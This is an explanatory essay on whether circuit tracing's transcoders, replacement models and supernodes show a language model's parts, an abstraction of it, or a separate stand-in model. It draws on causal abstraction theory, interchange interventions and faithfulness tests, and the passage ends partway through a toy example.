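# Do replacement models, transcoders and supernodes decompose a neural network, abstract it, or stand in for it?

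## What circuit tracing replaces, and three things the result could be

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining how a language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. The best-known version comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, who applied it in *Circuit Tracing* first to a small research model and then to a commercial one.

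In circuit tracing, researchers train a more readable substitute for some of a network's layers, put it in place, and trace the computation through the substitute instead of the original layers. They then sort the substitute's units into boxes with labels such as "Texas" or "say Austin". The boxes and arrows look like a diagram of the original network. They could be a diagram of its parts, a simplified account of what it does, or a diagram of something else that happens to give the same answers.

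### Inside the network

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and the model converts the final vector into a prediction of the next token. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, each layer has an attention step and an MLP step, and each step computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the starting vector plus everything earlier steps have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

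Attention moves information between token positions. If the text is "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model makes its prediction at the word "in", so information about Dallas has to reach that position from four words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons. In the simplest version, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If the sum is below a threshold, the neuron adds nothing to the stream. Otherwise it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how far the sum exceeds the threshold.

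Neurons seem the obvious units for an explanation because the MLP layer consists of them, and they worked fairly well in image models, where researchers found circuits of neurons that seemed to represent recognisable visual concepts. They work much less well in language models because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that the same problem affected an older line of language research that had tied single neurons to sentiment, syntax or bias. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

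The usual response is to look for directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and many of the entries match concepts that a person can name. This helps researchers see what the network represents at some point, but helps less with how it computes the next representation. As Dunefsky and colleagues explain, a dictionary entry usually mixes many neurons, each with its own threshold, so following one entry through an MLP layer to another can mean tracking an unmanageable number of neurons. Researchers can always run an experiment on a single input. But if it shows that an entry for Polish surnames activates a later entry, they still do not know whether an entry for English surnames would too, or whether the Polish entry sometimes fires without activating the later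 one.

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer. It is a wide network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few of its own units on any one token. Its units are called features, and researchers label them by looking at the text that activates them. Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model. To study a single prompt, researchers hold attention fixed, add back whatever the transcoders missed, and make some other adjustments. They can then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows between tokens, active features and candidate outputs show how strongly each one directly affects the next. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues show such a graph for the Dallas sentence in Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model. "Texas" features activate first, followed by "say Austin" features,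 and some arrows run directly from Dallas to Austin. Even a short prompt produces far too many features to read one by one, so researchers group those with a similar role on the prompt, such as all the Texas ones, into one labelled box called a supernode.

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers use it for: single neurons, directions in activation space, dictionary entries, and components of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that it can mean either an internal unit or the property of the input that the unit represents. A transcoder's feature is a unit in the transcoder, and "Texas" is a person's label for what it responds to, so a "Texas" feature does not imply that the original network has a Texas unit.

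### One clock, three accounts

Suppose a mechanical clock is in a closed case with only its face showing, and three people each give an account of how it works.

The first has opened the case. A falling weight turns a wheel, an escapement lets one tooth past at each swing of the pendulum, and the tooth counts of the wheels in between make the minute hand turn twelve times for each turn of the hour hand. This is an account of **parts**. Everything it mentions is inside the case and helps run the clock, so you could point to it, or pull it out and watch the clock stop.

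Someone else describes the clock with a rule. The clock holds a count of the minutes since twelve, adds one every minute, and returns to zero at 720; the hands display the count. The rule leaves out the wheels, but it still describes this clock and can be wrong about it. If someone pushes the minute hand forward ten minutes, then under the rule the hour hand should move five degrees. It does in a geared clock, but in a clock with a separate motor for each hand it would stay put, even if the two clocks had shown the same time all morning. The rule is an **abstraction**, a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to states of the clock, so that changing a variable has effects that match those of the corresponding change to the clock. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the formal theory of this relation as a way of analysing one system at several levels of detail.

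The last person never opens the mechanical clock's case. She buys a quartz clock with a glass back, sets it to the same time and describes its circuit board. Her description is accurate, and she can use it to predict what the mechanical clock's face will show as long as both keep good time, but it describes a **separate model**. If someone lengthens the pendulum, the mechanical clock will slow down, and she couldn't have predicted this from her description because the quartz clock has no pendulum.

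Circuit tracing fits none of these perfectly because it replaces only the network's MLP layers. The replacement model keeps the original token vectors, attention layers and residual stream. A closer comparison would be a clockmaker who swaps some of the original clock's wheels for glass boxes, adjusting each box until it turns the next shaft the way the old wheel did. That is a much tighter constraint than requiring two clocks to show the same time. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, makes the point with sorting algorithms. If two of them have to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. But the constraint covers only how each box turns the next shaft, so what happens inside the box can still differ from how the wheel worked. Olah also builds a small case in which a single transcoder diverges from the layer it imitates.

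A single reading also need not hold for a whole graph. Some of its features might correspond to things the original network computes, while others exist only in the transcoder.

### Smaller things and fewer details

It is easy to run parts and abstractions together, because people speak of "levels" in both cases. The levels are of different kinds.

Philosophers who write about mechanisms have a fairly demanding idea of what a part is. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) quotes a definition on which a mechanism produces its behaviour "by the interaction of a number of parts according to direct causal laws". Explaining a mechanism requires breaking it up, either by structure (this wheel, that spring) or by function (store energy, release it in equal doses). Each function must then be localised, meaning assigned to the component that performs it, before a list of functions counts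 as a list of parts.

Williams and colleagues, who draw on the philosopher Carl Craver, describe mechanisms nested inside mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single activity within a brain circuit, but a smaller mechanism produces that firing, with ion channels that open and close. Going down a level of mechanism means going from a whole to its working components. For a transformer, the sequence would run from the network to a layer, then to an MLP layer, then to a neuron.

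Levels of abstraction differ in how much detail a description includes, not in the size of the thing described. One can describe a clock's escapement by the exact shape of its teeth, as a device that lets one tooth past per swing, or as something that ticks once a second. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) treats levels of neural organisation and levels of explanation as orthogonal, so a researcher can choose one without settling the other. The best-known scheme for levels of explanation comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply Marr's scheme to neural networks and note that people already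 know essentially everything about the implementation, which is matrix multiplication with known weights, but don't know the algorithm.

The distinction matters for supernodes. A supernode of thirty features could be a larger component, whose members do different things that together produce a result, like the wheels of a gear train. It could also be a coarser description, which leaves out differences between the members that don't matter on the prompt being studied. Both would look the same on the page. Ameisen and colleagues group features that "share a facet relevant to their role on the prompt", which sounds like a coarser description, but they also want the members of a supernode to promote one another, which fits a component better.

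An abstraction can be correct even if none of its variables is a component of the system. For example, a clock has no wheel for the number of minutes since twelve. You have to work that number out from the positions of the hour and minute hands, and to change it properly you have to move both. The number still corresponds to a state of the clock, and the rule built on it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides such an explanation into a *what*, the high-level algorithm, and a *where*, the mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The *where* has to exist, or the explanation only describes outputs. But it doesn't have to be a separate place in the network. It may involve part of the activity of a thousand neurons that are also used for other things, and superposition is a reason to expect that it often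 will.

Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts. Many write as if it does, referring to "true" features and to carving networks at their joints, but Williams and colleagues doubt it. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations into coarser or finer units, an effect called feature splitting. Researchers tend to treat this as a defect because they expect a single correct division, whereas a biologist who studies both organs and cells does not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from the evidence, arguing that learned features do not uniquely decompose a model's activity and are underdetermined as mechanisms.

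This pluralism seems right, but it does little to support a doubtful graph. A mechanical clock can be described well by its individual wheels or by its gear train, but a diagram of a quartz clock's circuit board does not describe it. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A separate model can predict well on familiar inputs, but it would be more likely to fail on intervention.

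### What researchers call their own results

All three readings appear in the literature, sometimes within one paper.

Ameisen and colleagues break reverse engineering into four steps, the first of which is "decomposition into components". In their own project, this step consists of replacing MLP layers with transcoders, so they describe the result as a set of parts. In the introduction, though, they present the replacement model as something to study "as a proxy for the original model". In discussing related work, they place their method close to causal abstraction, but note that those methods usually need someone to specify a task in advance and theirs does not. They also warn that "our replacement model may use different mechanisms from the underlying model". These statements are compatible if the goal is to find parts, the replacement model is the tool for finding them, and experiments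 on the original network are meant to connect the two. On this reading, any claim to have found the original network's components depends on those experiments.

Dunefsky and colleagues make a smaller version of the same shift. Their abstract introduces transcoders as networks that "faithfully approximate" an MLP layer and ends on their promise for "decomposing model computations". But a transcoder is a second network, and showing that it approximates the layer well does not show that it divides the layer itself into parts without a further argument.

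In a LessWrong post that preceded their ICML 2026 paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and co-authors write that circuits found this way are "technically part of the replacement model" and that researchers "simply assume" they represent the original accurately. Two other papers use terms that also suggest a stand-in. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calls a transcoder a "functional substitute" for the module it replaces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calls it a "surrogate" and adds that the simpler attributions hold within the surrogate and that their usefulness depends partly on how good the approximation is.

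Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the replacement model to a laboratory organism studied in place of the one researchers care about, which here is the production model. The explanation is therefore in the first place an explanation of the replacement model. They acknowledge, however, that researchers test a graph by suppressing a transcoder feature and observing the original network's output. If the graph misdescribed the original, the effects predicted from it would tend not to appear. The check is therefore partly independent of the replacement model, even though the replacement model determines what researchers think to check.

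Lindsey and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop the method, use more cautious terms in their review. They file attribution graphs under "decomposing computations", but a graph offers a hypothesis to be tested by intervention. They also call the graphs "execution traces", meaning that each one records the steps for one input rather than the general procedure. They report that transcoders can agree with the original model on input and output, prompt by prompt, while breaking up the geometry of its internal representations.

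### Mechanistic faithfulness

These warnings concern what Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a substitute uses the same mechanism as the original rather than only producing the same outputs. In their extreme example, a transcoder with zero error on all of its training data might still have learned a fundamentally different function, and would then be badly wrong on unfamiliar kinds of input.

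Olah says the field took on this risk without quite noticing. A sparse autoencoder models what the activations contain. An awkward dictionary makes the network's computation hard to follow, but it doesn't give anyone a false belief about what the activations contain. A transcoder models how one set of activations produces the next, and it can be readable and accurate on ordinary text but wrong about the mechanism. Olah distinguishes this from a milder problem that he calls simplicity. A transcoder may capture the real mechanism but use many separate features where the network has one continuous structure, which makes the account harder to read. An account of the clock that lists every tooth as a separate part has this simplicity problem, whereas the quartz circuit board has a faithfulness problem.

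Other authors use "faithfulness" for the weaker property of matching outputs. The "faithfulness loss" that Dunefsky and colleagues use in training is the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's. Šekrst and Geld write that a cross-layer transcoder (one whose features can write to several layers) counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, and they criticise the method on that ground. Their description fits some usage but not the Anthropic paper's, in which matching outputs is explicitly not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name the two properties separately. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it produces the model's outputs, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal ones.

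These papers agree on the idea but measure it differently. Ameisen and colleagues perturb the replacement model and the original in the same way and compare the responses. Lange and co-authors call a circuit faithful if the features it marks as causally relevant match the intermediate computations that one would find by disabling components of the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition requires the explanation's intermediate activations to closely match the model's at every layer. Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. When Ameisen and colleagues adapt a replacement model to one prompt, they add the transcoders' errors back in, so its activations match the original's exactly by construction. They note that this does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

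An explanation that predicts a model's outputs correctly can still be wrong about how the model computes them, which matters to someone who wants to change the model from inside or know whether it carried out a certain step. A commenter on the LessWrong post cares about unfaithful circuits only so far as they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reply there describes two models that multiply perfectly, one by adding *x* to itself *y* times and the other by the method taught in school. They give the same answer on every input, so the commenter is right as far as someone who only needs the products is concerned. But adding seven to the repeated-addition model's running total halfway through makes its answer seven too high. The school-method model has digits and partial products at that stage and no such total, so explaining it as repeated addition would predict every product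 correctly but be of no use for the intervention.

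## How to tell a part, an abstraction and a separate model apart

Researchers can't tell from a network's answers alone whether a graph shows the network's parts, an abstraction of it or a separate model. They have to change something inside the network, and which of the three readings they are testing determines what they change and what they compare the result with.

### Parts

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called **mutual manipulability**, by which something is a component of the mechanism for a behaviour if it is inside the system, if changing it changes the behaviour, and if changing the behaviour changes it. The hippocampus meets these conditions for maze navigation in rats, because damaging it makes rats lose their way and its cells fire when a rat explores a maze.

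For a language model, the candidate might be a direction in one MLP layer's output that researchers have linked to Texas. They change the prompt from Dallas to Oakland and check whether activity along that direction drops. Then they return to the Dallas prompt, suppress the direction and check whether "Austin" becomes less likely. They need both checks because something that isn't a working part can pass one of them. The sound of a clock's ticking would pass the first, since it speeds up when the clock does, but muffling it doesn't affect the hands. Grit in the gears would pass the second because it can stop the hands, but resetting the clock doesn't change the grit.

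A transcoder feature can't pass this test directly, because it isn't inside the original network. Researchers first have to identify something in the original that corresponds to it, usually the direction along which the feature writes. If that direction passes, it is a plausible part of the original network, but the result doesn't show that the original activates it by the same rule as the transcoder. The change made along the direction should be about as large as the differences in activation that occur between real prompts, because a large enough change along almost any direction will alter the output.

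Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised the main objection to Craver's test in 2016. They argued that a rat's navigating consists of what its parts do, so any experiment that changes the navigating has already changed some of the parts and can't show an effect of one on the other. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that experimenters change the starting conditions, for example by putting the rat in a maze, rather than the behaviour as a whole. On their revised account, a component lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. This account suits neural networks well, because the prompt and the prediction are clearly separate from everything in between.

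Mutual manipulability tests components one at a time, but an attribution graph also represents how they connect. In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a standard for whole models, the **model-to-mechanism mapping requirement**. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components of the mechanism, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. For example, if you wag both index fingers to the left and right together and gradually speed up, they abruptly switch to moving in mirror image. A well-known equation predicts the switch, but its main variable is the relative timing of the fingers, and nothing in it refers to the parts of the nervous system that produce the movement. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the equation describes the switch without explaining it. By the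 same standard, an attribution graph could have nodes that all correspond to real components and still fail because its edges don't match the causal relations between them.

Mazviita Chirimuuta objected in 2014 that this rules out good explanations. Neurons in many brain areas divide their response by the activity of their neighbours, apparently through different biological mechanisms. We can use efficient coding to explain why this is useful without describing any of the mechanisms. Kaplan and Craver answer that they never required complete detail. A model may leave out whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon, as long as what remains corresponds to something in the mechanism. This seems reasonable, but it makes parts harder to distinguish from abstractions. If one variable may stand for a joint property of a thousand neurons, we need to know which such variables are legitimate.

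### Causal abstraction, step by step

*Causal Abstraction* gives a precise answer using causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from other variables. A neural network is already a causal model, *L* (for low-level), whose variables are its neurons. The proposed explanation is another causal model, *H*, with fewer variables and simpler rules.

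An intervention overrides the rule for one or more variables and holds them at chosen values, while everything downstream runs as usual. The map τ (tau) turns a full state of the network into a full state of *H*, and the map ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on *H*. In the most common version, constructive abstraction, researchers sort the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in *H*, and set aside any they want to ignore. For each group, they define a function that computes the variable's value from the neurons' values. The groups and functions together determine both τ and ω.

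*H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

Suppose someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting state into the simple model's terms. She must get the same state if she instead translates the intervention and runs the simple model with it.

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are never negative, and two neurons that copy them, so *n*₁ = *x*₁ and *n*₂ = *x*₂. The network outputs 3(*n*₁ + *n*₂). The proposed *H* has one intermediate variable, *S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and outputs 3*S*. The map from the neurons to *S* is addition. If we set the neurons to (4, 1), whatever the inputs were, the network outputs 15. The map gives *S* = 5, so *H* also outputs 15. The pairs (5, 0) and (2, 3) give 15 too, and the two outputs match for every other pair, so *S* is a valid high-level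 variable even though no neuron holds it. Setting *n*₁ to 4 and leaving *n*₂ alone is an intervention that ω doesn't cover, because *S* could then be anything from 4 upwards.

Suppose the output is instead 3*n*₁ + 2*n*₂. The states (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have *S* = 2, but the network outputs 6 for the first and 4 for the second. No rule for *H* can match both outputs, because it would have to return two answers for the same value of *S*. The sum leaves out which neuron the activity is in, and the output now depends on that.

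*Causal Abstraction* shows that every alignment of this kind consists of dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values whose differences don't matter. The paper illustrates merging values with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, saying that crimson makes it peck is misleading, because scarlet would too. "Red" is the better variable because it leaves out a difference that has no effect. Labeling a group of features "Texas" similarly assumes that the differences the label leaves out have no effect.

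### Swapping states between inputs

Researchers often use **interchange interventions**, which copy values from another run, because values set by hand may never occur when the network runs normally. They run the network on a source input, record the values of one group of neurons, and paste them into a run on a different base input. They then make the same swap in the high-level model and compare its output with the network's.

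*Causal Abstraction* demonstrates this on a small network that receives four shapes. The correct answer is "yes" if the first two shapes match and so do the last two, or if neither pair matches. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. The answer to each is "no", because exactly one pair matches. Copying the "first pair match" state from the source into the base run gives the algorithm two mismatched pairs, so it should now answer "yes". The network also answers "yes", although neither input produces that answer alone. The researchers had chosen the weights by hand to fit the algorithm, with four neurons for each pair, and they checked every swap. With 81 possible inputs, that meant 6,561 combinations of a base with one source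 and 531,441 with two.

Trained networks rarely match an abstraction exactly, so researchers score how closely it holds. They choose a measure of the difference between the two results, a range of interventions to sample from, and a way to summarise the differences, such as the average or the maximum. The usual choice is **interchange intervention accuracy**, the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, this reduces to ordinary accuracy.

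The choice of interventions can decide the result. In the earlier network, which outputs 3*n*₁ + 2*n*₂, suppose *H* outputs 2.5*S*. If each neuron can be 0, 1 or 2, *H* is wrong by 0.44 on average over all nine pairs and by 1 at worst, and it is exactly right only when the neurons are equal. But if a researcher happens to use only inputs with *x*₁ = *x*₂, *H* is right on all of them. It is also right after every swap that copies both neurons together, because the copied values are equal too. An abstraction can therefore match the network perfectly on one set of inputs and still be wrong in general.

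An imperfect score can be ambiguous as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a network that follows the shape-matching algorithm except on one pair of shapes, which it wrongly treats as matching. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different algorithm with that exception built in. They suggest that the simple algorithm, plus one mistake, may still be the better explanation. The algorithm that fits best is therefore not always the one that explains best, and a researcher can't tell from the score alone which one she has.

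### A separate model

A substitute is a separate model if it matches the original's outputs, and perhaps its activations, but responds differently when someone makes the same change inside both.

Suppose the original network has a single input *x*. Its first neuron copies *x*, its second neuron copies the first, and its output is three times their sum. The substitute is the same except that its second neuron copies *x* directly. The two networks have identical activations and outputs on every input, such as activations (2, 2) and output 12 for an input of 2. But if we hold the first neuron at zero in both, the original's second neuron and output also become zero, while the substitute's second neuron stays at 2 and its output is 6. The results differ because the second neuron depends on the first only in the original. Comparing the networks' normal activations would not reveal this difference.

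The researcher has to know which change in the original model corresponds to which change in the substitute. If she suppresses a transcoder feature and subtracts the wrong vector from the original, the two models will respond differently even if they share a mechanism. Some disagreement is also inevitable when the substitute is an approximation, and it usually grows with the size of the change. Small errors under a large change are therefore weak evidence of a separate model, much weaker than a predicted effect that is missing or reversed in the original. Agreement is evidence only about the interventions that someone has tried.

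### When a flexible map makes anything fit

The test for abstraction has a loophole. Sorting a trained network's neurons into groups often fails because of superposition. The usual remedy is to redescribe a layer before grouping, for example by recording the sum and difference of *n*₁ and *n*₂ instead of their separate values. No information is lost, since the original values can be recovered, but an intervention can now change the sum without changing the difference. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of neurons worked for a network that had learned the shape-matching task from data, but rotating the axes of a layer was enough to reveal the algorithm.

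Rotations are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. It also allows us to choose a map to suit the answer. Even the network that outputs 3*n*₁ + 2*n*₂ has a valid one-variable abstraction if we replace *S* with *W* = 3*n*₁ + 2*n*₂, although *W* is just the output renamed.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that works out the shape-matching answer in one step from all four inputs. It also records whether the first pair match, but nothing uses the record. An invertible map still turns this circuit into the three-step algorithm, by treating "the second pair match" as whether the record agrees with the answer. Setting "the first pair match" to true then requires setting the record and also rewriting the rule for the answer so that it uses only the last two inputs. The record fails Craver's test, because changing it alone doesn't affect the output.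 But the circuit implements the algorithm if the choice of maps and interventions is permissive enough.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is no isolated oddity. If the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least under interchange interventions. The proof needs a few further assumptions, which they consider reasonable:

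- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information about which input the network received.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, if a layer keeps all inputs distinct, each state identifies the input that led to it, so a complicated enough map can assign to that state whatever values the algorithm would have had on that input. After a swap, the map can produce a state that makes the network output whatever the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

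A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone would find one, so they also tried to train some. They compared three kinds of map: one that left the neurons as they were, a linear map similar to a rotation, and a flexible non-linear map made from an invertible neural network. On the shape-matching task, they used a small three-layer network with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the fit to the natural algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which looks like a finding about where the network does its computation. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map even reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

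Their other task used Pythia, a family of open language models. The model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which tracks the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But the non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. They scored lower on the fully trained small models, which still could not do the task, than on the untrained versions of those models.

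The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these untrained models, and in this one respect the experiments are more worrying than the proof. A network that has learned nothing can't be running the algorithm in any useful sense, so the map must have supplied the ability. Linear maps were less prone to this. During the largest model's training, their scores roughly followed the model's performance, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored close to perfect from the start. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task too.

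Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They allow that a network implements an algorithm under any map, because even a contrived map tells a researcher how to control the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. People want to know what the system will do on untried inputs or after further training, and almost never want to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three-step algorithm, we expect her to manage with arrows too. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, but a map that follows how the system encodes information might. They partly defend linear maps on the same grounds, since they know of no pretrained large language model yet that represents a high-level variable in a way that requires a non-linear map, although small recurrent networks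 sometimes do.

Only one of the three algorithms for the matching task fits the claim in their reply that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to learn, even with multi-layered invertible networks. That algorithm began by copying the first shape, and it stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small in that case. Learning the map was evidently not the obstacle for the other two algorithms.

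Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. Interchange accuracy was low, though the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. So testing on held-out data isn't enough to support a claim of abstraction if that data closely resembles the training set. The claim is more convincing if the researcher uses a simple map, tests it on a new kind of input, and shows that the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

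### Many explanations of one network

Even if researchers keep the maps simple, they may still find more explanations than they wanted. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, meant to find which logic gates the network used and where. The network was trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either.

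The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate consistent with its activations and those of the neurons feeding it. A circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

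The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced these counts, up to about four gates. A bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

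The 85 circuits show only that each subset can do the job alone, and nobody checked whether the full network relies on it. The 159 matches are stronger evidence, because each passed a test that intervened on the network. However, XOR is an extreme case. It has only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation has very few chances to fail. The drop in the counts when a network has several tasks fits this. Language models have far more varied tasks, which might lower the counts further, but they also have far more neurons, which might raise them, and nobody can search one exhaustively to find out.

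*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* offers two responses. One is to stop expecting a single explanation and ask only for good predictions and control. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different basic quantities but predict the same results. The other is to add stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. In the paper's experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

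When two different accounts of a network pass the same test, this is a bigger problem for a list of parts than for an abstraction. Two abstractions of the same network can both be correct, since each only claims that certain interventions have certain effects. Finding a second one refutes the claim that the first is the network's only algorithm, but not the first abstraction itself. If a neuron computes "both inputs are true" according to one list of parts and "at least one is true" according to another, and both lists pass the test, then passing the test doesn't establish what the neuron does.

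### Can one description pass more than one test?

The same thing can often be both a part and an abstraction. In the network that outputs 3(*n*₁ + *n*₂), each neuron is a part, and so is the pair. The sum *S* is an abstraction of what the pair does. A box labelled "sum" around the two neurons would therefore count as both. If the neurons also did other jobs, the box would no longer isolate a component dedicated to adding, but *S* could still be a correct abstraction.

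A description of a separate model can also be a correct abstraction of the original. The chain and the parallel network give different outputs when someone holds the first neuron at zero. But if *T* is the sum of a network's two neurons, both networks output 3*T*, and this stays true when someone sets both neurons together, whatever the values. A description of the parallel network in terms of *T* is therefore also true of the chain, and becomes false only if we add that the second neuron reads directly from the input. Likewise, the boxes in an attribution graph could be correct for the original network even if the individual features and arrows inside them are not. A researcher who wants to make claims about what is inside the boxes has to intervene on the features as well.

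## One layer replaced by a transcoder

These tests are simplest to apply when one transcoder replaces a single MLP layer. Researchers can read every weight in both, so they can compare how each computes its output from its input.

A per-layer transcoder receives the same vector *x* as the MLP layer and processes it in two steps. In a simplified version of the notation that Dunefsky and colleagues use, these are

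*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

TC(*x*) = *Dz* + *c*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of the matrix *E*, and a decoder vector, which is a column of *D*. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is on a given input, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the output when active. The constants *b* and *c* are learned offsets.

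A simple MLP layer has exactly the same form. The transcoder differs in being much wider and in how it is trained, which is to minimise

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error in predicting the layer's output. The second penalizes feature activity so that few features are active at once, and λ sets the trade-off between this sparsity and accuracy. Many later transcoders limit activity in other ways. TopK transcoders keep only the *k* most active features on each token, and JumpReLU transcoders give each feature a threshold below which it stays at zero.

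Transcoders help with circuit tracing because they make connections between features easy to calculate. The direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token is the first feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the second feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is calculated from the weights and is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues used this idea to find which tokens would directly activate a feature in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, without running the model on any text. The top tokens for one feature included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

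A sparse autoencoder can use the same two equations, but it is trained to reproduce its own input. Suppose an MLP layer writes a vector that makes "Austin" more likely. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output reconstructs that vector after the layer has produced it. A transcoder has to predict the vector from the layer's input alone, so its encoder amounts to a hypothesis about what triggers the layer. The hypothesis can be wrong even if the feature is easy to label. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. Transcoder features therefore seem no harder to interpret, but this test can't detect a wrong trigger.

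### Memorising a point that the network doesn't

Olah built a small network to show such an error. He calls the work "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a few minutes of remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting.

The network returns the absolute value of each number in its input. It uses two neurons per number:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

If *x*₁ is 0.4, the first neuron gives 0.4 and the second gives zero. If *x*₁ is −0.4, the first gives zero and the second gives 0.4. Nothing connects *x*₁ to *y*₂. Each number in the training inputs is random, either zero or between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs recovers the network's neurons almost exactly.

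Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated point was *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network has no special treatment for *p*, but the transcoder learned a feature that does, of the form

*p* · ReLU(*a*(*p*·*x*) − *b*)

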